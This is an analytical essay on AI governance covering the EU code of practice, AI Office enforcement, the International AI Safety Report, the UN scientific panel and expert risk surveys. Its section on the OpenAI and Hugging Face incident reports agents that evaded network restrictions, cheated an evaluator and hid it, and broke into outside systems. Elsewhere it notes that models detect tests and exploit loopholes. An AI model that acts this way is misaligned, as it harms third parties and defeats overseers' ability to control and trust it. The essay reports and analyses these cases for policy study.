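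CDT pointed out that recital 110 of the Act lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. It argued that scale matters as well as novelty, because a bias in one widely used model can reach every product that companies build on it. It also cited research finding that larger models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against it. Finally, it noted that developers must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, yet the draft did not oblige them to look for such problems beforehand.

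The legal argument is close. The condition that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities is in a binding article, while discrimination appears only in a recital. But an interpretation that excludes discrimination is hard to defend when the legislators themselves gave it as an example. The dialect research is CDT's strongest point because it suggests discrimination can meet that condition. If a prejudice grows as models become more capable, it is at least partly specific to the more capable models.

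CDT was also right that other laws leave gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished systems, not to the models inside them. A firm that builds a shortlisting tool on another company's model must reduce the discrimination it can reasonably fix, but it usually cannot retrain the model. The model's developer could retrain it, but the third draft did not require the developer to look for discrimination as a systemic risk or to pass on what it found about bias. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

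The Commission has since designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface. She considers the DSA the main framework for the risks that ChatGPT's design and use pose to fundamental rights, elections and minors, but adds that it does not regulate how developers train models. The gap that CDT described has therefore narrowed for the largest services but remains for models inside smaller products.

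### Developers' objections

The drafters explained many of their changes in notes to each draft. The second draft had numerical targets, such as a justified "unacceptable" tier for 100 per cent of identified risks. The third draft dropped them all, and the drafters said that companies could game one of the targets. They also replaced a fixed six-month cycle of new tests with more flexible triggers, to avoid unnecessary work.

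The December draft called for companies to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, with sensitive passages removed. The March draft required this only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The drafters said the change would bring the code closer to the Act. The Center for Democracy and Technology responded that secrecy had become the default.

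These changes mostly reduced developers' work, but others increased it. Companies had to keep records of serious incidents for 36 months instead of 12, and the requirement for independent outside assessment became stronger. CDT welcomed the outside assessments but noted that assessors had to examine only the risks that the developer had selected, so they would have no duty to report any that it had overlooked.

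Some developers thought the final text still went too far. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said it created legal uncertainty and included measures far beyond the scope of the Act. Google signed, but warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. xAI accepted the safety chapter but called the copyright rules overreach. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

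Meta's legal complaint has some merit, since a voluntary code should not create new duties. But Meta remains subject to the Act whether or not it signs the code, and it can show compliance in other ways.

### What signing does

The code does not carry the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. According to the drafts, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signing it still has practical advantages. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Office will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and Bertuzzi reported that they could also expect smaller fines.

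A company that does not sign the code has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The code therefore affects companies that reject it, because it is the obvious standard for judging their measures.

Signatories may withdraw at any time. A company can also opt out of a chapter, but must then show in another way that it meets the duties the chapter covers. Some 26 companies signed early on, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 21 full signatories.

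| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and others |

Uptake of the code has been good for a voluntary text. All the companies behind the leading American models signed it except Meta. Chinese developers are absent from the signatories, which matters because many of them release models for anyone to download, and developers cannot change or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

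### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The rules on general-purpose models applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Refusing a request for information can also lead to a fine, and the powers cover any company offering a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

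The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of the developers, describes the requests from their side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests showed that the AI Office expected developers to have written their documentation and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

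The AI Office is thus using the code's chapters as a checklist for all developers, including those that did not sign, as the Commission's guidance said it would. It also chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the code consistently. The requests are only a first step, and no fine or order against a developer seems to have followed by early December.

The AI Office's capacity is one constraint. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission wants to add 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030.

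Enforcement also depends on politics. Before August, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". One of the organisers, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's own party, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

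### Which of the four risks have occurred

Of the systemic risks the code lists, cyber offence has the clearest record of real incidents. AI companies had already found criminals and state-linked groups using their tools in attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, days after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

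These intrusions are also the best evidence for loss of control, since nobody had told the models to attack those targets. They were much smaller than the large-scale threats the code addresses, so they are better evidence that the code lists the right dangers than that those dangers have fully arrived.

The Hugging Face intrusion also exposed a problem with enforcement. Uuk notes that the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the intrusion fell into a legal grey area. The code's drafters had wanted signatories to assess systemic risks during development as well, and on this point a signatory's voluntary commitment may go further than the Act requires.

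No comparable case has become public for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Touzet warned the AI Office not to neglect biological risks just because there had been no visible "warning shot". Seventeen months without an attack is also weak evidence about the risk of a rare and catastrophic event, and safeguards that developers added in 2025 may have helped to prevent one.

For harmful manipulation, the answer depends on the definition. The $632 million in AI-related investment fraud that the FBI reported for 2025 matches the large-scale fraud described in the third draft. But those fraudsters could probably have managed with ordinary models, and a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced models. Applying that condition to manipulation as strictly as to discrimination might have meant dropping both.

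### Harms outside the list

AI-made child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent are the clearest harm outside the four named risks, and both English workshops also missed them. The survey on the first draft included a question on how the list should treat this material. The second draft placed it among the additional risks, and it never became a named risk.

In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material from Grok appeared there. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Commission used the Digital Services Act (DSA). The AI Office could not yet enforce the AI Act against model developers, so a longer list of systemic risks in the code would not have let it act sooner. But xAI had signed the code's safety chapter five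 months earlier, and would have been committed to assessing this danger if the list had named it. The DSA applied because X is a very large platform, and it would not have required the same risk assessment from a small app with an equally harmful tool.

Legislators then banned AI systems that generate such material, in the 2026 law that postponed the high-risk rules. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and is a much stronger response than an entry in a voluntary code.

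Discrimination is harder to check because a rejected job applicant rarely learns that a model played a part, so the absence of well-known incidents is weak evidence that nothing has happened. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights beside the code's four named risks as dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address. A signatory that concentrates on those four could therefore still face questions about fundamental rights.

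The AI Office has to review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The office could propose restoring discrimination as a named risk, but the change would bind only signatories who sign the updated code.

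## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

When the drafters of the EU code chose which risks to list, they considered whether international reports already recognised each one. The best known of these reports is the *International AI Safety Report* ("the Report"), whose chair, Yoshua Bengio, also chaired one of the code's working groups. In 2026 he became co-chair of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Report and the panel both review research for governments and leave policy decisions to them.

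### Writers, reviewers and the chair

In November 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to produce it. The UK also provides the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent home for it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). An interim edition came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

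More than 30 people write the Report. They send early drafts to specialists, then a consolidated draft to three groups of reviewers: senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments. Companies that reviewed the 2026 edition included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but none of the listed writers works for a developer of leading models. Bengio and colleagues state that the government nominees gave "technical feedback only" and that the writers had full discretion over the content.

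Under the procedures the UK government published in 2024, the chair and the secretariat seek consensus among the nominees. If the nominees cannot agree, the chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides. The nominees then see a near-final version, and the Report can include the views of those who still disagree. Bengio can decide without a vote, which gives him more power than the leaders of JTC 21, the European standards committee, who need national bodies to approve a standard.

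The report's editions record little dissent. The interim edition noted one differing view, from Ireland's representative, who thought the language made humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. The 2026 edition has no section for dissents, but it carries a notice that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any writer or adviser, or any government. Like a similar notice in the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines, it leaves readers unable to tell whether the nominees all agreed or whether some disagreed and were content to rely on the notice.

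### The missing country

Thirty countries nominated reviewers for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The 2026 edition lists 29, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States backed the first full edition but is absent from the second. Bengio confirmed at the 2026 edition's release that the US government had declined to support it.

Its reasons can only be inferred, but the decision fits the Trump administration's opposition to global AI rules, which Common Dreams covered during the Delhi AI summit later that month. The Report contains no rules, but it came out of a series of summits meant to coordinate policy, and its sponsors planned to present it at the Delhi summit.

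The absence of a US nominee changed the politics of the 2026 edition more than its science. Many of the writers work at American universities, including Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and most of the leading American developers reviewed the draft. But nominees are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list, and the United States, where companies develop most of the leading models, now has no nominee to do so.

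### The risks that the 2026 edition left out

The first full edition covered almost every risk associated with general-purpose AI. The second narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The table compares the two editions with the UN panel's first report, published in July 2026, and leaves out risks that all three cover at length, such as cyberattacks, loss of control and effects on jobs.

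| Risk | Report, 2025 | Report, 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Covered | Dropped | Covered |
| Environmental damage | Covered | Dropped | Covered |
| Privacy | Covered | Dropped | Covered |
| Copyright | Covered | Dropped | Mentioned in passing |
| Concentration of the AI market | Covered | No section of its own | Covered |
| Loss of human autonomy | No section of its own | Covered | Covered |

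Bengio said the change followed extensive consultation. His reasons were that careful analysis is most useful at the frontier, where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower Report would complement other work, including the UN panel's. The team also cited the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park, which emphasised safety risks at the frontier. But it also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy, so it would have supported the broader scope equally well.

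Dividing the work was sensible, but the Report's team was relying on a panel that did not yet exist. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members the same month the narrower Report came out. The panel went on to cover most of what the Report had dropped, except copyright, which neither body now examines in any depth.

The most detailed criticism of the Report's scope came a year before the change. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responded to the first full edition a week after it appeared. Dobbe works in system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and rules. On this view, a chatbot that answers medical questions accurately in tests may still be unsafe in a hospital where tired staff stop checking it. Dobbe welcomed the Report's brief mention of system safety but objected that it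 concentrated on technical fixes. He also noted that it did not explain how its list of risks was chosen or whether the list was complete.

The 2026 edition addresses the complaint about the list by giving a criterion and naming what it excludes. It does less to address Dobbe's larger argument, because it drops bias and environmental damage. Both depend heavily on how organisations use and power AI systems, so they are among the subjects on which system safety has most to offer. Still, Dobbe is listed as an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition.

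The narrower scope may also affect the EU code. Its drafters removed discrimination from their list of named risks in March 2025, although the Report had covered bias two months earlier. A review of the code is due by July 2027. If the AI Office considers restoring discrimination to the list then, and again asks whether international reports recognise the risk, supporters could not rely on the newest edition of the Report and would have to cite the UN panel instead.

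### The UN panel

The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. It voted to approve the panel's members the following February (Euronews, 2026). The 40 experts come from all five of the UN's regional groups and serve for three years. They act as individuals, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government. Two members are listed under the United States and two under China. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

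The panel must publish a report each year and may add thematic briefs on urgent subjects. It is not allowed to examine military uses of AI. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Brookings (2026) notes that the report informed the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which the UN invited all 193 member states. The Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the report was published.

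The founding resolution said little about how the panel should work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, attributes this to a disagreement over government influence. The bloc wanted governments to have some administrative guidance over the panel and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for such influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text that did not even say who would write the rules of procedure.

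Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of the technology industry and of the UN's own agencies, which compete for money and mandates. Neither separation is complete. Four of the 40 members work mainly at large American technology companies. Oweke writes that member states did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but that office now coordinates it.

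The panel's funding is a further difficulty. The panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private funder, the Omidyar Network Fund, for the support that made its work possible. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems it assesses. These links do not show that anyone changed a finding, but they matter more because the resolution did not settle the panel's rules on conflicts of interest.

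### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies base their case on what they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may commit to measures that do not work, and one that waits for proof may act too late.

The EU has legislated both too early and too late. The first draft of the AI Act was written too early to include separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them. The EU banned systems that generate sexual deepfakes about nine years after the software began to spread. By then the United Nations panel could cite an estimate that 1.2 million children in eleven countries had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes.

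The panel's July report explains why evidence is slow to emerge. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and governments mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models have memorised the answers to public tests, and others can recognise when they are being tested. Research on economic effects comes mostly from rich countries, and its findings can conflict. Employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect.

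Which mistake would be worse for a government to make depends on how much harm each would do and whether it could be undone. Both bodies leave this judgement to politicians. The panel suggests ways to shorten the delay, such as monitoring systems after release, building incident databases and giving independent testers deeper access to models.

These suggestions show how hard it is to assess evidence without recommending anything. The panel's mandate calls for findings that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. Yet it wrote that AI systems that act on their own are "a step change that demands action", and that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the design of systems. This is hard to distinguish from a recommendation. The Report keeps closer to the rule, partly because it describes the safeguards that companies and governments already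 use and how well these work.

### Governments and the wording of science

The usual model for such bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988. Its scientists write the long reports, but governments must approve the short summaries line by line.

| | The Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Over 30 writers under one chair | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed | Experts whom governments nominate |
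| Governments' role in the text | Their nominees comment on a draft | None | They approve the summary line by line |
| If people disagree | The chair decides | Members need only broadly agree | Delegates negotiate until they reach consensus |
| Time between main reports | About a year | About a year | Six to seven years |

Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, describe the benefits and drawbacks of having governments accept the IPCC's summary. All 195 participating governments have accepted it, so none can easily dismiss it later, and the assessments became the scientific basis for the Paris Agreement. But this process brings political negotiation into a scientific text, which slows the work and may let governments influence which findings the summary emphasises or softens.

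There is evidence that the IPCC's scientists have been too cautious as well. In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated several effects of warming. They attributed this to scientific norms that reward restraint and make dramatic claims riskier for a researcher's reputation than mild ones. In 2007, for example, the IPCC left rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its numerical projections of sea-level rise because the published research gave no firm basis for including them, so the top of the projected range was not an upper limit.

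If scientists' own caution is part of the cause, keeping governments away from the text does not remove it from the AI bodies' work. The UN panel still needs broad agreement among 40 people, and the Report's writers depend on published studies. The AI bodies are too new for a similar comparison over decades, and some of their critics think they exaggerate. Ireland's representative made a version of that complaint in 2024.

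The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a middle option, in which governments would approve the panel's text by a two-thirds vote and objectors' dissent would appear in footnotes. A few determined delegations can hold up a sentence under the IPCC's rule, but under this proposal they could only have attached a named objection to it. The negotiators instead gave governments no role in approving the text. This protects the findings, but no government has committed itself to them.

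### The people who recur

Bengio is the most prominent of many people who appear in more than one of these processes.

| Person | Role in the Report | UN panel | Other expert processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Co-chair | Chaired a working group for the EU code |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Senior adviser, 2026 | Member | |
| Teresa Ludermir | Senior adviser, 2026 | Member | |
| Hoda Heidari | Author, 2025 | Member | |
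| Balaraman Ravindran | Contributor, 2025 | Member | |
| Marietje Schaake | Senior adviser, 2026 | | Helped lead the drafting of the EU code |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser, 2026 | | Linked to the OECD's 2023 definition of AI |
| Miles Brundage | Informal reviewer, 2026 | | Co-chaired the Oxford workshop |
| Mark Coeckelbergh | | Member | Sat on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group |

At least five of the UN panel's 40 members had worked on the Report. Lucia Velasco, lead author on the study of scientific panels, also wrote for the 2026 edition.

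Some overlap in membership is inevitable, since few people have both the technical knowledge and the patience for this kind of work, and it helps each body avoid repeating the other's research. It becomes a problem when readers treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation. Pooling judgements improves accuracy because different people make different mistakes, so it helps less when the same people are in both pools. The UN panel also cited the Report when describing the evidence dilemma. A minister who finds the same warning in both is reading one argument twice, though about 35 additional experts signed the second version.

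### How the February statements aged

The 2026 Report described what AI could do at the time, so readers can compare its statements with the state of the technology ten months later.

In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December, the leading agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The UN panel cited a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. Even if it doubled every four months, half an hour in February would have become less than three hours by December. The comparison is rough, because "often" is a looser standard than "reliably". Still, a minister who relied on the February figure in the autumn would have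 greatly underestimated what the agents could do.

The Report stated that leading systems had reached gold-medal level on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In July 2026, systems from two Chinese companies scored 100 per cent on that year's contest, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026).

Both February statements were accurate when they appeared but soon became underestimates. The climate research suggests that errors would fall in this direction, although the cause here is probably the speed of the technology more than anyone's caution. A yearly report on a field that moves this quickly will be out of date for most of the year, and the International AI Safety Report acknowledged that progress might accelerate.

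Their more general description of AI's abilities as "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at a hard task and fail at an easier one, has lasted better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own staff on any task taken from its work.

In the Report's most useful statement, Bengio and colleagues warned that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. Within months, agents at OpenAI did something similar on a scale that affected another company.

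### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. Without anyone directing the individual steps, some of the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

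The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to this subject, publishing *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September. The brief draws on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An agent is "misaligned" when it pursues goals that conflict with what people intended.

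The brief explains how training can produce such goals. Developers reward an agent for success, usually with an automatic score. An agent that raises the score without doing the task properly also earns the reward, so training may strengthen that behaviour. Researchers call this reward hacking, or reward tampering if the agent interferes with the scoring itself. The panel found that greater ability can make both problems worse, because a more capable agent is better at finding loopholes and concealing what it has done.

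In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel's first lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and safeguards were not advancing as fast as the systems. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly break safety instructions.

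The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, and that stopping one incident does not show that people could stop a more capable agent. It made no recommendations but reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. It argued that failures can cross company and national borders, and that no single company or country sees enough of them to recognise every pattern.

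The panel published the brief only about two months after the events, in an "advance unedited version", as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Oweke had pointed out in June that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel faced the evidence dilemma in its own work and chose to publish early. The brief also relied heavily on what the two companies disclosed, a problem the panel had described in July, although METR's investigation provided a partial check.

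### Misalignment or misconduct

Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) rejected the panel's reading in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the system had not failed, because its developers gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They consider this a familiar failure of secure design and oversight, and think that calling it misalignment shifts the blame from the company to the model.

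They also objected to the panel's language. The panel noted in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices". Elsewhere, however, it wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of other agents. Tucker and colleagues argue that an agent's written reasoning is only plausible text, not evidence of intention. Salvaggio had criticised the panel's July report for leaving out the people who build AI. The note may be a reply to such criticism, but the panel did not apply it consistently.

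Tucker and colleagues prefer liability, under which a company pays for the damage it causes. The panel discussed this option and saw difficulties, such as proving what caused a loss, deciding what counts as reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. Tucker and colleagues reply that corporate misconduct already justifies action, without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe. They add that the industry benefits from dramatic accounts of its models, and that the panel is opaque.

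The dispute continues an older one in the Commission's High-Level Expert Group, where Virginia Dignum was among the members who opposed warnings about artificial general intelligence in the group's guidelines.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. The panel accepts that OpenAI's choices produced the behaviour and that its security was poor. If the agents took harmful shortcuts that OpenAI never wanted, they were misaligned in the panel's sense, whoever was to blame. Tucker and colleagues are right that a reader who learns only what "agents" did may forget to ask who trained them. The people who made OpenAI's decisions would still be liable. Hugging Face, for instance, could claim for damage to its systems without showing that an agent had intentions.

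They disagree about whether ordinary remedies will be enough. If the cause was careless security, then better isolation, stricter oversight and the threat of damages should prevent a repeat. If training gives agents goals that their developers did not choose, security has to hold against systems that become better at defeating it, and a company could take reasonable care and still fail. The summer's events don't show which explanation is right, because weak security and misaligned behaviour were both present. A case in which a capable agent tried to get around strong safeguards would be better evidence, whether or not it succeeded.

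## Two Delphi studies: ranking AI risks and mapping disagreement on EU policy

The UN panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control over AI is. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland had already asked 272 experts for similar estimates on 24 AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported that the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki ran an earlier and much smaller Delphi in 2024, asking 29 people about AI policy in the European Union to find where they disagreed.

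### Where the 24 risks came from

The experts in the MIT study rated a list of risks they had not chosen. It came from the database in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which compiled existing lists.

Their search returned 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices which papers were likely relevant, and they stopped when it no longer found useful ones. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Other experts' recommendations brought the total to 74 by December 2025. The team copied every risk in these documents word for word, 1,725 in all.

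The team sorted the risks by starting with the six areas of a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models and revising the categories whenever a risk didn't fit. The risks that most often didn't fit were failures of AI systems themselves, security flaws, and races between developers or weak regulation. After several rounds, the team had seven domains divided into 24 subdomains, which cover 1,506 of the risks. The rest were too vague to classify or were not really risks.

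According to MIT's Sloan School of Management, the first version had 777 risks in 23 subdomains. The number of risks has since more than doubled, while the number of subdomains has gone up by one. The categories may have been about right from the start, or they may be broad enough to fit almost any risk.

There is some evidence for the second explanation. The repository mentions sexual images of real people, which neither English workshop had listed as a separate threat, but it puts them under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", along with cheating at school, blackmail and impersonation. It puts child sexual abuse material under toxic content, next to profanity. An expert who rated the fraud category gave one answer for everything in it, so it is impossible to infer that expert's view on deepfakes from the rating.

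This method also cannot find a danger that is missing from every general list. The team excluded documents that were not in English or that dealt with only one kind of risk or one industry. Only two of the 74 documents covered AI welfare (the possibility that some AI systems could suffer), and 7 per cent covered the risks of many AI agents interacting. The average document covered eight of the 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues present this as a reason to have a combined list, and it is a good one, but the experts who later rated the list could not add to it because the MIT team, like many Delphi organisers, had skipped the open first round.

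### The panel and the three rounds

Saeri and colleagues wanted people who could tell 24 technical risks apart, so they required at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. They emailed people they had identified, asked participants to suggest colleagues, posted an open self-nomination form, and approached professional networks. The first two routes reached 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey, so about 110 of the 272 respondents seem to have come through the form or the networks. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

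Of the 211 experts who gave a region, 79 per cent were from Europe or North America, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. Twelve worked for governments and nine for companies that develop the most advanced models.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Lack of transparency had 163 raters and environmental harm had 34. This saved people from guessing about subjects they had never studied, but each risk was then rated by people who had chosen it as their field and who tend to think it matters.

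The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, experts saw charts of everyone's answers and could read each other's anonymous comments, which is the fuller kind of feedback that Rowe and Wright recommend. A language model wrote the summaries that appeared above the comments. At least one expert disputed a summary in a later answer, which suggests that people were reading them. To save time, the survey also filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, which made it easiest to leave them unchanged. In total, 214 experts, or 79 per cent, finished all three rounds.

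### The severity scale

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause in the next five years. The levels were defined for ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No impact, or slight irregularities |
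| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

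Suppose an expert puts 10 points on negligible, 20 on minor, 30 on substantial, 25 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. With these levels scored from 1 to 5, the expected severity is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.75, or 3.15, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. The study averaged these figures over everyone who rated the risk.

Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers described the second scenario in one sentence to avoid steering people towards a particular policy, and they accept that different experts will have imagined different measures.

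A consensus threshold applied only to separate questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. At least 90 per cent of the answers had to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60 per cent had to be on the median itself. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50 per cent.) The severity ratings had no threshold, so the finding about 18 risks is an average rather than a panel consensus.

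### The results

| Risk | Experts in this field | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
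| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity. Their means differ by at most 0.05 points, so their order is not meaningful. "Dangerous capabilities" refers to what an AI system can do, such as deceive people or help design weapons, regardless of who is directing it. "Competitive dynamics" refers to a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems.

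With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: the first three in the table, environmental harm at 12 per cent, and inequality and unemployment at 11. All 24 stayed at 5 per cent or more. The environmental harm figure comes from the smallest group of raters, at most 34 people. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities fell furthest, each by about ten points. One expert thought small nudges from governments could do a lot to ease a race between developers, for instance by getting them to share information about incidents. Ratings fell for every risk, but that shows little more than that experts think sensible precautions help. The study included no question about which precautions would help.

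The researchers chose the 10 per cent line themselves and describe it as a reference level for comparing the risks. The interval for false information starts at 8.9 per cent, so a slightly different panel could have led to a count of 17 risks or fewer.

As a different check on the results, all 272 experts chose, from all 24 risks, up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 per cent. Both had also scored high on severity, but overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns and only twentieth by severity.

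### Adding up the risks

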